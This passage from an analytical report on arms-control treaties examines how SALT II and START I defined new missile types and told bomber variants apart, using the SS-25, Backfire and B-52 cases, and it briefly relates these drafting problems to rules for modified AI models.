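A treaty could also combine the two methods, counting declared warheads while inspections continued and switching to full-capacity numbers with a higher limit if inspections stopped for, say, a year. New START had no such fallback. Such a rule would have given each government an agreed way to judge the other's force without inspections, though it would not have forced Russia to readmit inspectors.

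## Deciding when a modified missile is a new type

Under START I, a missile's warhead count depended on its type, and modifying an existing type did not change its count. Engineers replace motors, guidance and fuel throughout a missile's service life, so the treaty had to specify how much change made a missile a new type. SALT II had needed a similar rule twelve years earlier because it allowed each side only one new type of land-based missile. Its rule led to a long dispute over the Soviet SS-25 missile, and START I's negotiators wrote theirs after that dispute.

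### One new missile for each side

SALT II barred both sides from flying or deploying any type of ICBM that had not flown by 1 May 1979, with one exception. Each side could test and deploy one new type of light ICBM, which meant a missile no heavier than the Soviet SS-19 in launch weight or throw-weight. In the text published by the American Presidency Project, an ICBM was new if it differed from those already flown in any one of these respects:

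- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 percent

Each side tried to fit the exception to its own plans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984). The United States first proposed a ban on all new ICBMs, then asked for an exception for one new type with MIRVs so that it could build the MX. The Soviet Union wanted the exception limited to a single-warhead missile because it planned to replace the SS-11 with one. It later offered to accept a total ban, but by then the United States had decided to keep the MX. The compromise allowed each side one new type of missile with up to ten warheads.

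The Carter administration also sought a much stricter limit on changes to old missiles, covering even their guidance systems and reentry vehicles. The Soviet Union objected, and so did the Pentagon, which wanted to make improvements of its own. American officials realised that changes smaller than 5 percent would be hard to detect with aerial photographs and remote sensors. The two delegations agreed on the substance of the 5 percent rule in 1978. One senior American official expected it to permit "endless, elegant modifications" to existing Soviet missiles, within fixed limits.

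The fixed baseline kept states from avoiding the rule through a series of small changes. If a state lengthened a missile by 4 percent and later by another 4 percent, the result would be about 8 percent longer than the 1979 version and would therefore count as a new type.

The 5 percent limit in SALT II applied to decreases as well as increases. After the sides had settled on that figure, the Soviet delegation suggested restricting only increases, which would have let either side develop any number of smaller missiles. The final text restricted both, but allowed a decrease of any size if it came only from carrying fewer reentry vehicles or decoys, along with less propellant. Without this exception, an ordinary test with fewer reentry vehicles could have created a new type. For example, if a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg carries three reentry vehicles of 150 kg each, testing it with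 two cuts the throw-weight by 15 percent.

### Freezing the permitted missile

Because a missile changes during its test programme, the negotiators fixed only the number of stages and the propellants of the one permitted new type at its first flight. Its length, diameter, launch weight and throw-weight could vary until the 25th launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first. After that, each had to stay within 5 percent of its value at that launch. If the throw-weight was 1,000 kg at the 25th launch, every later missile's throw-weight had to be between 950 and 1,050 kg, unless the exception for lighter loads applied.

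The treaty required the measurements in the last twelve launches of the series to stay within 10 percent of one another, so that a state could not fly widely different missiles up to the 24th launch and then choose a convenient one for the 25th. It also froze the maximum number of reentry vehicles at the highest number flown by then. The owner had to notify the other side of the first launch and of the launch that triggered the freeze, so both sides knew which flights set the baseline.

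Without a freeze, a state could have used its single allowance for a series of different missiles. The freeze did not entirely prevent this, because it took effect only after the first dozen or so launches. Until then, a state could test two quite different missiles under one allowance if they had the same number of stages and the same propellants.

### The SS-25 and the SS-13

In late October 1982, the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a solid-fuel missile with MIRVs, and told the United States that this was its one new type. On 8 February 1983, it tested another missile, the SS-25, from the same site at Plesetsk. The SS-25, known in Russia as Topol, had three stages, solid fuel and one warhead, and could be launched from a truck. When the United States asked about it, the Soviet Union called it a permitted modernisation of the SS-13.

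The SS-13 was a convenient missile for the Soviet Union to name as the SS-25's predecessor. Like the SS-25, it was a three-stage, solid-fuel missile with one warhead, so the SS-25 passed the tests for number of stages and type of propellant. The Soviet Union had first flown the SS-13 in 1965 and had deployed only 60, after trouble with its motors and guidance. American intelligence had paid it less attention than more important missiles and never obtained complete data on its launch weight or throw-weight.

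American officials said privately in early 1983 that the two missiles differed substantially in dimensions and throw-weight. But after a review that March, President Reagan said it was difficult to get "hard and fast evidence" of a violation. His administration's first compliance report, in January 1984, called the SS-25 a probable violation of the new-type rule. A year later, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) dropped the word "probable", citing convincing evidence from two years of tests.

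*SALT Shakers* (Miller, 1985) reports that the administration insisted the two missiles differed by more than 5 percent, but that by July 1985 nobody had said publicly by how much. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the SS-25 had exceeded the limit narrowly or by a wide margin.

The Soviet Union disputed the baseline rather than asking for a looser reading of the 5 percent rule. It said American analysts had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight because they had collected inaccurate data on its payload. In June 1985 the Soviet news agency Tass said that no second new type existed and that Reagan knew it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

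The larger the difference the Americans had measured, the larger this error would have had to be. Suppose analysts had estimated the SS-13's throw-weight at 100 units and the SS-25's at 150. For the SS-25 to be within 5 percent of the SS-13, the older missile's true throw-weight would have had to be at least 150 ÷ 1.05, or about 143 units. The American estimate would then have been 30 percent too low. An error that large is conceivable for a missile tested in the 1960s, but it is hard to attribute to poor radar.

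Some of the difference may have come from the definition of throw-weight. Unlike the SS-13, the SS-25 had a bus. If Soviet engineers moved guidance equipment from the last stage to the bus, the throw-weight would have risen even though the rocket lifted the same total weight. That might explain why the two governments disagreed, but it would not have helped the Soviet case, because SALT II counted the bus as part of throw-weight.

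The Federation of American Scientists concluded in 1984 that without conclusive measurements the SS-25 could not be called a violation, though it broke the spirit of the limit. This was a fair reading of the evidence available then, but data that the Soviet Union supplied for START I in 1991 suggest that the missile was a violation. The throw-weight was listed as 600 kg for the SS-13 and 1,000 kg for the SS-25, about two-thirds more. START I measured throw-weight in its own way, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is far larger than a 5 percent rule would allow. START I also listed the two missiles as separate types.

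The negotiators could have avoided the argument by including missile measurements in SALT II's agreed data. The data listed how many launchers each side had but gave no measurements, so neither side was committed to a figure for the SS-13. The negotiators could also have named the missiles that each side was allowed to modernise, as the Federation of American Scientists suggested. They had done something similar for the SS-16, a Soviet missile that the treaty banned by name, along with its third stage and reentry vehicle.

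### The reentry vehicle's share of throw-weight

The American government had a second charge that would apply even if the Soviet explanation was correct. Under SALT II, if an old type of single-warhead missile had a bus, its reentry vehicle had to weigh at least half the throw-weight. The rule was meant to stop a state from deploying a missile with one small warhead and enough spare lifting power to add more later.

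For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg, the reentry vehicle had to weigh at least 500 kg. American analysts reportedly put the weight of the SS-25's reentry vehicle at 40 to 50 percent of the missile's throw-weight. This rule applied only to types flown before May 1979, so the Soviet Union brought the SS-25 under it by insisting that the missile was an SS-13. The White House relied on this in 1985 to argue that the SS-25 broke one rule if it was a new type and the other if it was an existing type.

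Soviet officials replied that the real reentry vehicle weighed more than half the throw-weight. They implied that the test flights had carried a lighter instrument package instead. After four or five flights, American analysts had too little data to rule this out.

The Soviet Union had another defence that it chose not to use. For old missiles without a bus, the minimum weight of the reentry vehicle was much lower. It only had to weigh as much as the lightest one that the same side had flown on a type with MIRVs. The SS-13 had no bus, so Soviet lawyers could have argued that the lower minimum applied to its descendant, the SS-25. The argument was weak, because the SS-25 plainly had a bus.

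The military danger was small even if the American figures were right. Two 450 kg reentry vehicles would have left only 100 kg of the missile's 1,000 kg throw-weight for the bus, its fuel and the guidance equipment, which usually took up about half the throw-weight. To carry two, the Soviet Union would have had to build much lighter reentry vehicles. The Federation of American Scientists doubted that the SS-25 could carry a second one, and pointed out that many American defence officials favoured a move toward mobile missiles with single warheads because such missiles are hard to destroy and poorly suited to a first strike.

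### Encryption and the end of SALT II

Both accusations depended on weights that the United States could estimate best from telemetry, but the Soviet Union encrypted much of the telemetry from the SS-25's tests. American surveillance ships in the Bering Sea, near the impact zone, were also out of action during at least one flight.

SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except when doing so "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The treaty left each side to decide whether the other's encryption impeded its verification. According to Miller, the wording was vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt. A more precise rule would also have required the United States to reveal which signals it could intercept and use. When the United States complained, the Soviet Union asked for more specific charges, which American officials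 could hardly make without revealing the same information.

Miller argues that the rule on new types was clear and that only the facts were in dispute. That is mostly right, although a rule that depends on measurements needs an agreed way to obtain them. He recalls that in the mid-1970s the United States suspected that new Soviet silos were for missiles, and the Soviet Union gave it information showing that they were not, which settled the matter. Releasing old test data on the SS-13 might also have settled the dispute over the SS-25, if the data supported the Soviet account. But by 1985 the Soviet Union was refusing to discuss SALT II complaints in the two countries' joint commission, on the ground that the United States had never ratified the treaty.

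On 10 June 1985 Reagan said that the United States would keep observing SALT II for the time being. He also called the SS-25 a violation that the Soviet Union could not correct, since nobody can undo a flight test, and reserved the right to build a second new American missile in response. The United States was already developing two, the MX and a small single-warhead missile nicknamed Midgetman, and the limit of one new type would eventually have blocked one of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* reported that in October Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed that the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-25 and called it "an unquestionable violation" of Soviet assurances.

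On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. On 28 November, it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles, which put it over SALT II's combined limit of 1,320 on such bombers and launchers for missiles with MIRVs.

*Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987) lists the SS-25 first among four Soviet violations of SALT II. The others were encryption, hiding which launcher went with which missile, and having too many launchers and bombers. Reagan's main reason for abandoning the treaty was the overall pattern of violations, though he also cited the growth of Soviet forces and slow progress in arms talks. The treaty would also have expired at the end of 1985. The SS-25 dispute was therefore only one of the reasons SALT II ended, but it gave the treaty's opponents an example that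 was easy to explain.

### START I's definition

START I kept the same basic method but changed the measurements and raised most of the percentages. The American commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, lists the tests. A missile had to pass only one of them to count as a new type.

| Measurement | Difference that made a missile new under SALT II | Difference that made a missile new under START I |
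|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any | Any |
| Liquid or solid propellant in a stage | Any | Any |
| Length of the missile | More than 5 percent | At least 10 percent, measured without the front section |
| Length of the first stage | Not listed | At least 10 percent |
| Diameter | More than 5 percent, at the widest point | At least 5 percent, in the first stage |
| Launch weight | More than 5 percent | At least 10 percent |
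| Throw-weight | More than 5 percent | An increase of at least 21 percent, with a change of at least 5 percent in first-stage length |

SALT II and START I treated changes exactly at the threshold differently. SALT II required a difference of "more than" 5 percent, so a length increase of exactly 5 percent did not make a missile a new type. START I required "at least" 10 percent, so an increase of exactly 10 percent did.

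To count as a new type, a missile had to differ from every earlier declared type, but the difference could vary. It could differ from one old missile in the number of stages, from another in propellant and from a third in diameter. The throw-weight test was stricter because the state had to show both the 21 percent difference in throw-weight and the 5 percent difference in the first stage against the same old missile. Otherwise, it could have compared throw-weight with a weak older type and the first stage with a different one.

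START I no longer relied only on throw-weight, the measurement that had caused the trouble with the SS-25. A state can demonstrate a higher throw-weight by loading more onto the same rocket, but it needs a different motor or different tanks to lengthen the first stage. Inspectors can also measure a first stage. The treaty defined its length as the length of the solid motor, or of the combined liquid tanks, so a state could not gain length by adding an empty section.

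The parties also exchanged technical data for each existing missile and kept the data for types they later retired, partly to provide the missing baseline for comparison with new missiles. If a state claimed that a missile was a new type because of its launch weight, the other side could weigh the old and new missiles or determine their weights by another agreed method. The parties left the weighing procedure for later but had to agree on it before deployment began.

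Moving a missile to a different kind of base did not make it a new type. If a state put an old submarine-launched missile in a silo, the missile counted as both an ICBM and an SLBM and kept the same number of attributed warheads.

### One missile under both rules

A hypothetical missile has a launch weight of 40,000 kg and a throw-weight of 1,000 kg. Its owner builds an improved version with a launch weight of 42,800 kg, which is 7 percent more, and a throw-weight of 1,150 kg, which is 15 percent more. Every other measurement is the same.

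| Test | SALT II | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Launch weight up 7 percent | Over 5 percent, so new | Under 10 percent, so not new |
| Throw-weight up 15 percent | Over 5 percent, so new | Under 21 percent and no change in the first stage, so not new |
| Result | New type | Old type |

Under SALT II, the owner could fly the improved missile only by using its single allowance for a new type, if that allowance was still unused. Under START I, the owner could fly and deploy the missile freely within the overall limits, but the missile would keep the number of warheads attributed to the old type.

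Under START I, raising the throw-weight further would not have made the missile a new type if the first stage stayed the same. At 1,300 kg, an increase of 30 percent, it would still have been an old type. It would have been a new type if the owner had also lengthened the first stage by 5 percent.

### Which label a state wanted

SALT II allowed only one new type, so a state with several missiles in development wanted the others to count as old. The Soviet Union defended the SS-25 by claiming it was not a new type. START I had no such quota and let a state develop new missiles within its other limits, but it barred testing an old type with more reentry vehicles than the treaty attributed to it. A state that wanted to add warheads therefore had a reason to call its missile new.

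Suppose a missile is attributed with one warhead and its owner wants to modify it to carry three. If the modified missile is still the old type, the owner cannot test or deploy it with three warheads. If it is a new type, the owner can do both, and each missile counts as three warheads.

Classifying a missile as a new type could also lower the warhead count. Suppose a state has 50 missiles, each attributed with ten warheads, and replaces them with improved ones that carry four. If the replacements are the same type, they count as 500 warheads unless the state can use the limited downloading rules. If they are a new type tested with four, they would count as 200, provided the minimum based on throw-weight was no higher than four per missile.

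The different incentives explain why START I's percentages were mostly higher. A low threshold made SALT II stricter because it caught small changes that might hide a forbidden missile. It would have made START I more lenient, because a state could have made minor alterations to a missile to escape the warhead number already assigned to it. The American commentary says that the parties wanted a state to undertake "significant effort", including engineering work and flight tests, before its missile could count as a new type. Drafters therefore have to know the consequences of classifying a missile as new before they choose the percentage, and the same will be true of rules for modified AI models.

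A treaty can also give a state reasons to call some modified missiles old and others new. If one treaty had combined SALT II's limit of one new type with START I's warhead numbers, a state might have called one missile old to save its allowance and another new to change the number of warheads counted for it. Fixed measurements limit this choice better than the owner's declaration, but only if the other side can check them.

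### The 21 percent bargain

The throw-weight test was the last open issue in the START I negotiations. The two governments settled it in July 1991, when Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev met in London. The presidents signed the treaty in Moscow on 31 July.

The detailed rules show that the SS-25 was still the main concern, but the American worry had reversed since 1983. The missile carried one warhead and was counted as carrying one. If a small change were enough to make it a new type, the Soviet Union could produce a version with several warheads on much the same rocket. A high throw-weight threshold made that harder.

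The increase also depended on how far the test missile flew, because a rocket can carry more over a shorter distance. For this reason, a state normally had to demonstrate a new ICBM's throw-weight over at least 11,000 km, or 10,000 km if the missile could not fly that far, according to the American commentary on START I's agreed statements, published by the Federation of American Scientists.

For missiles based on the SS-25, the parties removed the 10,000 km option. The Soviet Union had already flown the SS-25 with its heaviest load to more than 10,000 km. It could have put a heavier load on nearly the same rocket, flown it a shorter distance and presented the extra load as an improvement. For example, if the shorter flight accounted for 6 percentage points of a 21 percent increase in load, redesign would have accounted for only the other 15.

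The SS-25's throw-weight was 1,000 kg. A missile derived from it counted as a new type if it could carry at least 1,210 kg to 11,000 km and its first stage was at least 5 percent longer or shorter, or if it met one of the other tests. The agreed 21 percent increase in throw-weight would have meant much less without the stage-length requirement and the test distance.

### Prototypes and early test flights

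Under START I, a missile that qualified as new was at first a prototype, which did not count toward the treaty's central limits. It remained a prototype as long as its owner had flown no more than 20 and had deployed no launchers for it, and it had no attributed warheads or throw-weight.

This exemption gave engineers time to change or abandon a design before it counted toward the state's warhead total. Midgetman, for example, was a prototype when the parties signed the treaty. The treaty barred prototypes from submarine bases and from the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases, to keep a state from using the exemption to build a hidden operational force. The exemption ended with the 21st flight, even if the state said it was still experimenting.

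A country might have tried to keep a new missile's official throw-weight low by testing it with light loads. The *Throw-Weight Protocol* prevented this by requiring tests that demonstrated at least the greatest throw-weight the missile could theoretically deliver to 11,000 km, or to 9,500 km for a submarine-launched missile.

The protocol normally excluded a missile's first seven flights, when it may carry an unusual load. An early flight counted only if its throw-weight exceeded the highest later figure by more than 20 percent or 250 kg, whichever was less. If the highest later figure was 1,000 kg, the margin was 200 kg, so an early flight at 1,150 kg would not count, but one at 1,250 kg would. If the highest later figure was 4,000 kg, the margin was 250 kg, because 20 percent would have been 800 kg. A state could therefore test a slightly heavier load in an early flight without it counting,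 but could not keep a much larger demonstrated capacity off the record.

If a state deployed the missile before its eighth flight, there would be no later flights from which to determine its throw-weight, so the parties agreed to settle the figure in their joint commission.

### Topol-M and Yars

Russia's successor to the SS-25, the Topol-M, came very close to the 21 percent threshold. According to commonly published figures, launch weight rose from about 45.1 tonnes to about 47.2 tonnes, an increase of about 5 percent, and throw-weight rose from 1,000 kg to 1,200 kg, an increase of 20 percent.

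On those figures, the increase in throw-weight would have made the Topol-M a new type under SALT II, but neither increase was large enough to make it one under START I. An increase of 20 percent, just below the 21 percent threshold, suggests that Russia may have designed the missile to stay under it, but the figures are too rounded to confirm this.

Whether the Topol-M was classed as a new type or as a version of the SS-25 made little practical difference to its warhead count, because Russia deployed it with one warhead. The SS-25 had an attributed number of one, and a new type tested with one reentry vehicle would probably have counted as one too.

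Whether a missile counted as a new type mattered much more for the RS-24 Yars, a missile with MIRVs that closely resembles the Topol-M. Russia first flew it in May 2007, while START I was still in force. Russia could not test the Yars with more than one reentry vehicle if it was legally a version of the SS-25 or the Topol-M, but if it was a new type, Russia could fly it with several and treat it as a prototype for the first 20 flights.

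The resemblance alone does not show whether the missile was a new type, because a 5 percent change in first-stage diameter, about 9 cm on a stage 1.8 metres wide, would have made it one. Public estimates of the Yars's size and weight are too rough for tests this fine. The other side would have needed the treaty's data exchanges and inspections to check the claim.

Russia put the Yars into service only after START I expired in December 2009. New START then counted the warheads each deployed missile actually carried, so Russia no longer needed a missile classified as a new type to avoid the warhead number attributed to an older one.

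## Telling variants apart by visible differences

Measurements such as length and launch weight distinguish one missile type from another, but a treaty may also have to distinguish versions of a single type. For example, one aircraft may carry long-range cruise missiles while another with the same airframe only refuels other planes. SALT II and START I put such variants under different limits, so each side had to tell the other's variants apart, often from satellite photographs.

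### Every aircraft counts unless it looks different

Under the SALT II text published by the American Presidency Project, every bomber of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber. Once the owner equipped one bomber for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km, the others of its type counted as cruise-missile carriers too. The owner could exempt an aircraft only by showing a relevant difference that the other side could see.

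This default affected how the United States modified its B-52s. In October 1981 the US Air Force planned to convert 105 of its 172 B-52Gs into cruise-missile carriers and leave the other 67 as ordinary bombers. If the two groups had looked the same, all 172 would have counted toward SALT II's limit of 1,320 on cruise-missile bombers and launchers of missiles with MIRVs, wasting 67 places. The United States therefore chose to give the converted aircraft strakelets, small fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage.

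GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982) questioned a plan to spend another $35 million on strakelets for the 96 B-52Hs. The Air Force intended to convert every B-52H, so there would be no unconverted ones to distinguish from the rest. The B-52H also had larger engines than other B-52s, and the Soviet Union had recognised this difference during the SALT II talks. GAO suggested that a cheaper mark might be enough if the aircraft needed one at all.

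A rule of this kind must also specify when a converted aircraft starts to count. Under SALT II, an aircraft counted once it left the "shop, plant, or other facility" that had converted it. American officials still disagreed in November 1986 about when this applied to the bomber that took the United States over the limit of 1,320. According to the Los Angeles Times' *With B-52 Conversion, U.S. Will Exceed SALT II Limits This Week*, some thought the violation had occurred three or four weeks earlier, when the plane moved outdoors with its missile attachments. Others thought it would occur when the plane flew to its base in Texas. The treaty's wording favours the earlier date, though "other facility" might mean the whole site rather than one building.

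### Functional and external differences

The stricter of SALT II's two standards for a visible difference was the functionally related observable difference. This was a visible feature showing whether an aircraft could perform a mission the treaty limited: serving as a heavy bomber, or carrying cruise or ballistic missiles with ranges above 600 km. The other side had to be able to verify the feature by national technical means, and the aircraft's owner could take steps to help.

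The looser standard required only an externally observable difference, such as a painted stripe, even if it had no effect on what the aircraft could do. The lack of a bomb bay, by contrast, is a functional difference from a bomber.

The negotiators accepted external differences as enough to distinguish existing heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles from those without. The risk was smaller for these bombers because a misclassified B-52 still counted toward the overall limit of 2,400 and was left out only of the 1,320 limit. The strakelets fell between the two standards because they also held enlarged air inlets that cooled the plane's systems, including those supporting the cruise missiles.

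The treaty applied the stricter standard to 31 Soviet Myasishchev aircraft, known in the West as Bisons. The Bison was a heavy bomber type, but the Soviet Union used these 31 as tankers. It agreed to give them functionally related observable differences, to show that they could not perform a heavy bomber's mission, within six months of the treaty's entry into force, which never happened. The Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers in the 1978 data, already above the limit of 2,400, so it would have had to give up another launcher or bomber for each tanker that counted as a bomber.

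The negotiators exempted the Tu-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tu-95 heavy bomber, by agreeing to treat it as a different type. This spared the Soviet Union from altering the aircraft, but an exemption by name gives the other side nothing to check if the owner later adapts the aircraft for bombing. The parties therefore limited the exemption to the Tu-142's "current configuration", allowed improvements only for anti-submarine work, and stated that the exemption set no precedent.

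For cruise missiles, the treaty required only an external difference. If one missile could fly more than 600 km, every missile of its type counted as long-range, and a single test flight beyond 600 km was enough to establish this. A shorter-range version was exempt only if it looked different from the outside. If a state built a 500 km missile with the same body as its 1,000 km missile but a smaller fuel tank inside, both would count as long-range, and any bomber equipped for either would count as equipped for long-range missiles.

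### START I's broader test

START I replaced both standards with a single one, "distinguishable", which it applied to heavy bombers, long-range air-launched cruise missiles, mobile ICBM launchers and missile canisters. Two items were distinguishable if the other side could tell them apart by their functional and external differences, taken together. It could observe these differences by national technical means or, if it found that evidence inconclusive, during an inspection.

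According to the American commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, there always had to be a functional difference between variants. If that difference was inside the item, the owner also had to add an external one that inspectors could see. The external difference did not have to be large enough for satellites to detect, and the owner did not have to park the aircraft where satellites could photograph it.

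The owner chose the features and demonstrated them to the other side at an exhibition. If the other side found them inadequate, it could complain to the treaty's joint commission. The commentary describes an "implicit obligation" to choose meaningful features. That reading is reasonable, but an implicit obligation is a weak basis for a complaint.

These distinctions mattered a lot because moving one American cruise-missile bomber to the category for other nuclear bombers normally lowered the warhead count by nine.

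The new test gave inspectors better evidence than a photograph, since they could look at the equipment that determined what a bomber could carry. Owners also no longer had to pay to reshape an aircraft so that the difference would show in satellite images. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-10*, START II would have gone further, with exhibitions and inspections of the nuclear weapons that each kind of bomber was equipped to carry.

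START I depended more on access to the aircraft than SALT II did. SALT II's functional differences had to be visible from outside the country, so they would have remained useful if relations broke down. Under START I, the decisive difference could be inside the aircraft, and the external difference could be too small to see from space. If inspections had stopped, the other side might not have been able to classify new or newly converted aircraft.

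### The Backfire bomber

Visible differences help only when the two sides already agree that some version of the aircraft belongs under the limit. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on this for the Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire. The Soviet Union described it as a medium-range bomber for use around its borders and at sea. Many American officials thought it could also attack the United States.

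SALT II classed a future type of bomber as a heavy bomber if it could perform a heavy bomber's mission in a manner "similar or superior" to existing ones. But the negotiators left the criteria for judging this to a joint commission, so the treaty had no agreed test for the Backfire.

Croker's *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a study from a 1979–80 State Department seminar, gives competing evidence on the bomber's range. Early American analysis put the maximum at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles (about 8,800 to 9,600 km). The first version fell short of this, and a redesign with longer wings improved its range. Later studies by American aircraft companies and by Canadian and British agencies found that a Backfire could probably bomb the United States without refuelling if it flew one way at high altitude and landed in a third country.

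The CIA's estimate of the bomber's range remained well below the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate. According to The Space Review, the two agencies disagreed about how much fuel the aircraft could carry. American satellites gathered data on it throughout the 1970s, but photographs show an aircraft's outline better than the volume of its fuel tanks.

Even an agreed fuel load would not have settled the matter, because, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) points out, range also depends on payload and launch point. Croker gives an unrefuelled combat radius, the distance a plane can fly out and still return, of just over 2,500 nautical miles, or about 4,600 km. That was too short for a round trip to a target 5,500 km away, the distance SALT II used as its ICBM threshold. But by these figures the plane could fly to Seattle and back from Anadyr, a Soviet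 base on the Bering Sea about 4,000 km away. Whether it was intercontinental therefore depended on where it was based.

In-flight refuelling would have extended the Backfire's range further. The bomber had a refuelling probe, a visible feature related to its function, but a probe is of little use without tankers. Press reports in 1974 said that the Soviet Union had no refuelling fleet, although SALT II later listed the 31 Bison tankers. American negotiators were reluctant to press the issue of refuelling because their own bombers relied heavily on tankers, which Washington wanted to keep out of the talks. They therefore used estimates of unrefuelled range, which weakened their case.

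Officials in Washington also disagreed about whether to judge the plane by its capability or its likely use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count it because it could reach the United States. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency placed more weight on where the Soviet Union had deployed it. About half the force belonged to naval aviation, and the plane's main missions were in Europe and at sea.

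Both arguments had merit, but bargaining decided the question. If the Backfire had counted, the Soviet Union would have insisted on counting American nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe, some of which could reach Soviet territory. Defense Secretary Harold Brown also cared much more about protecting American cruise missiles than about counting the Backfire.

In January 1976, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered to exempt the 120 Backfires already built and count every later one. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, refused, Kissinger proposed a separate cap of 275 until 1982, but they could not agree on that either.

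### Promises in place of a classification

The two governments eventually left the Backfire out of SALT II and dealt with it in a separate Soviet statement, which Brezhnev handed to President Carter on 16 June 1979. The Soviet Union promised not to enable the plane to strike American territory, whether by increasing its radius of action or by refuelling it in flight, and not to raise its production rate.

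The written statement did not give the production rate. Carter asked the Soviet side to confirm that it was 30 a year, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko refused to answer. Brezhnev confirmed the figure the next day, after an angry exchange. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more Backfires before the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985.

The production limit was the more useful promise because it set a number that did not depend on anyone's estimate of range. But it did not settle what would happen if production slightly exceeded that number. Croker reports that Senator Carl Levin wondered whether building 31 or 32 in a year would justify abandoning the treaty.

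The promise about range was much weaker. Senators objected that the Soviet Union was promising not to give the Backfire a capability it already had. The United States said that any significant improvement in range or payload would be inconsistent with the statement, and the Soviet Union replied that American interpretations did not bind it.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee wanted the Soviet Union to accept explicitly that the assurances were legally binding. It rejected a proposal to count each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic weapon and each American FB-111, a smaller bomber, as half of one. At that rate, 400 Backfires would have taken up 300 of the 2,250 places in SALT II's final limit. A fractional count suits an aircraft that is only partly strategic, but the committee expected the Soviet Union to refuse to count the Backfire at all.

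The argument about range returned when the Soviet air force temporarily sent Backfires to Arctic bases in 1983 and 1984. Soviet naval Backfires had used the same bases since 1975. In 1985 the White House judged the air force deployments inconsistent with the 1979 promise, "based on the U.S. estimate" of the plane's radius of action, a figure the two governments had failed to agree on. In 1986 the Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* still listed the Backfire as capable of intercontinental missions.

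START I barred each side from putting nuclear weapons on an airplane not originally built as a bomber if the plane could fly 8,000 km or more, or if its integrated planform area was over 310 square metres. Planform area is the area of an aircraft seen from above. It is easier to check than range because analysts can measure it in a satellite photograph. Larger aircraft can usually carry more fuel, so planform area is a rough proxy for range, though it would be misleading for a small aircraft with unusually large tanks.

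### A test for drafters

Three questions help a drafter decide whether to accept a proposed difference between variants.

1. Is it tied to the function in dispute? Removing the Backfire's refuelling probe would have made refuelled flights harder, but its range on internal fuel would have stayed the same.
2. Is it costly to reverse? Neither treaty's definition asks this directly, but it matters as much as the other two. A crew can paint over a marking in a day, whereas rebuilding a bomb bay takes long enough that the other side may notice and respond.
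3. Can the other side see it with the access it is likely to keep? A feature visible from space will outlast an inspection regime. If there is no visible difference, as may be the case with two versions of an AI model, the safer default is to count both.

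## Counting conventional and nuclear versions of the same delivery system

A nuclear missile and a conventional one can be identical except for the warhead, and a crew that can fit one kind of warhead may be able to fit the other. The negotiators of START I and New START had to decide whether missiles, bombers and submarines with conventional weapons should count toward a nuclear limit. They counted long-range ballistic missiles whatever they carried, sorted air-launched cruise missiles partly by the date of their first test, and exempted bombers and submarine tubes that the owner had converted. They never agreed on a way to tell nuclear from conventional cruise missiles on ships and submarines.

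### Ballistic missiles count whatever they carry

START I defined a reentry vehicle as a part of the missile that delivers a weapon, without requiring the weapon to be nuclear. According to the American commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States did this deliberately to close a loophole. If only nuclear reentry vehicles had counted, a state could have left missiles out of its total by declaring that they carried conventional warheads.

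The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (text from Equipo Nizkor) closed a similar loophole for whole missiles. Once a state had tested or deployed one ballistic missile of a type to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon carrier, even if its owner gave it another purpose.

New START also counted conventional reentry vehicles, but they used up less of the warhead limit than under START I because New START counted the warheads actually loaded on each missile. Twenty-four Trident II missiles with four conventional warheads each would have counted as 96 of the 1,550 warheads allowed and 24 of the 700 deployed missiles and bombers allowed. START I attributed eight warheads to each Trident II, so the same missiles would have counted as 192 warheads.

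The main advantage of counting both versions is that nobody has to determine whether a warhead is nuclear. New START's inspectors could take neutron readings, but a reading is valid only on the day of the inspection. The owner could replace a conventional warhead with a nuclear one a week later. If both versions count, the swap does not change the total.

New START did not count decoys or ballast on nuclear missiles, so a state might have tried to pass off conventional reentry vehicles as ballast. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the parties therefore agreed not to put nuclear and conventional reentry vehicles on the same missile, a combination both considered militarily useless.

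### The argument over conventional prompt strike

The rule mattered in 2009 and 2010 because the United States was considering putting conventional warheads on a few of its long-range missiles, to hit targets anywhere in the world quickly without using a nuclear weapon. It said the plan was not directed at Russia.

Russia at first wanted to ban conventional ICBMs. Semenov (2021), in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, reconstructs its case from leaked American cables. Russia mainly objected that nobody can tell a conventional ICBM from a nuclear one in flight. Officers of the Russian General Staff added that conventional warheads are less powerful, so an attacker would need several missiles for one target, and Russia's early-warning system would detect them. A missile aimed at Iran or North Korea might also have to fly over Russia. Moscow also worried that other countries,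 including neighbours such as Ukraine, would build conventional ICBMs.

The United States offered to notify Russia before a launch. This would have reduced the risk of a mistake only if Russia believed the notice, and in a crisis, an attacker with nuclear missiles would have a strong reason to send the same notice.

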